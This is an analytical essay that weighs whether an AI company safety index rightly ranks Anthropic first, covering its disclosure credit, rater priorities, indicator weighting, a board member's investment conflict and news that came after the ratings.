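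Anthropic earns some credit for disclosure that is weak evidence of how safely it behaves. Its best grade on the Index is for information sharing, where it was the only company to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a specification of how they should behave. The panel's treatment of audits is a stronger example. Anthropic's commitment to outside audits drew praise and raised its grade for safety frameworks. The lack of an audit counted against it under risk assessment, where a reviewer complained that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

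Raters still have good reason to reward disclosure. Stein-Perlman could criticize Anthropic's evaluation reports in detail only because Anthropic had published them, and a rater who gave no credit for publishing would encourage companies to publish less. Anthropic would also still lead the Index without the information sharing domain.

### The raters' outlook and ties

All three raters worry about catastrophic risks from future AI, as Anthropic's founders did, and this may help the company's grades. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policies have always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that current models do, including ordinary chatbot errors. A rater who shared her priorities would give much less credit for the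 RSP. But the Index also grades current harms, and Anthropic got the highest grade there as well. The Index's publisher admits that this domain relies heavily on benchmarks and reported incidents, so it probably understates the real harm, which makes Anthropic's B- weaker evidence against Khlaaf's criticism.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are open to a more specific objection. One asks whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The other asks whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Answering a rater's questions isn't a safety practice, and endorsing a ban is a political position. Neither item can account for Anthropic's lead, however. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey too. If the ten indicators had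 equal weight, each would be worth at most about 0.07 points of the overall score, compared with a lead of 0.38. (The reviewers choose their own weights, so this is only a guide.)

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded the institute and sits on its board, according to Future of Life Institute's *Our people* and *Jaan Tallinn*. He is also an early investor in Anthropic. Amodei approached him in early 2021, and the stake has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). A director of the organization that publishes the Index therefore has a large financial interest in the company it ranks first.

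The institute's main safeguard is that outside reviewers set the grades. It averages the grades of seven reviewers, chosen partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute picks the reviewers and the indicators, and its staff collect the evidence. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one or two reviewers drove a result. Its account of the Index's methods and limitations should mention Tallinn's investment but doesn't.

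There is little sign that the investment helped Anthropic. Tallinn used to be an investor director of DeepMind, which came third. He is also on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement against Anthropic. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to AI training, including Anthropic's, in December 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. David Krueger also signed it, publicly calling Anthropic unsafe a few months after the seven-member review panel he served on ranked it first. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI had also ranked Anthropic first.

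### Evidence since the ratings

The Index's evidence stops at June 3, 2026, and later news is mixed. Mowshowitz reported in October that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This was the kind of outside review that the Index's panel had found lacking.

In September, however, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. The refusal matters for a company whose reputation rests partly on openness, and the panel already preferred OpenAI on outside testing. But one refusal doesn't establish a policy or show that the model was dangerous.

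A lower score for pre-release testing by outsiders would hardly affect the ranking, because that testing is only one of six indicators in one of six domains. If indicators and domains are weighted equally, falling from full marks to zero on it would lower Anthropic's overall score by about 0.12 points, less than a third of its lead over OpenAI.
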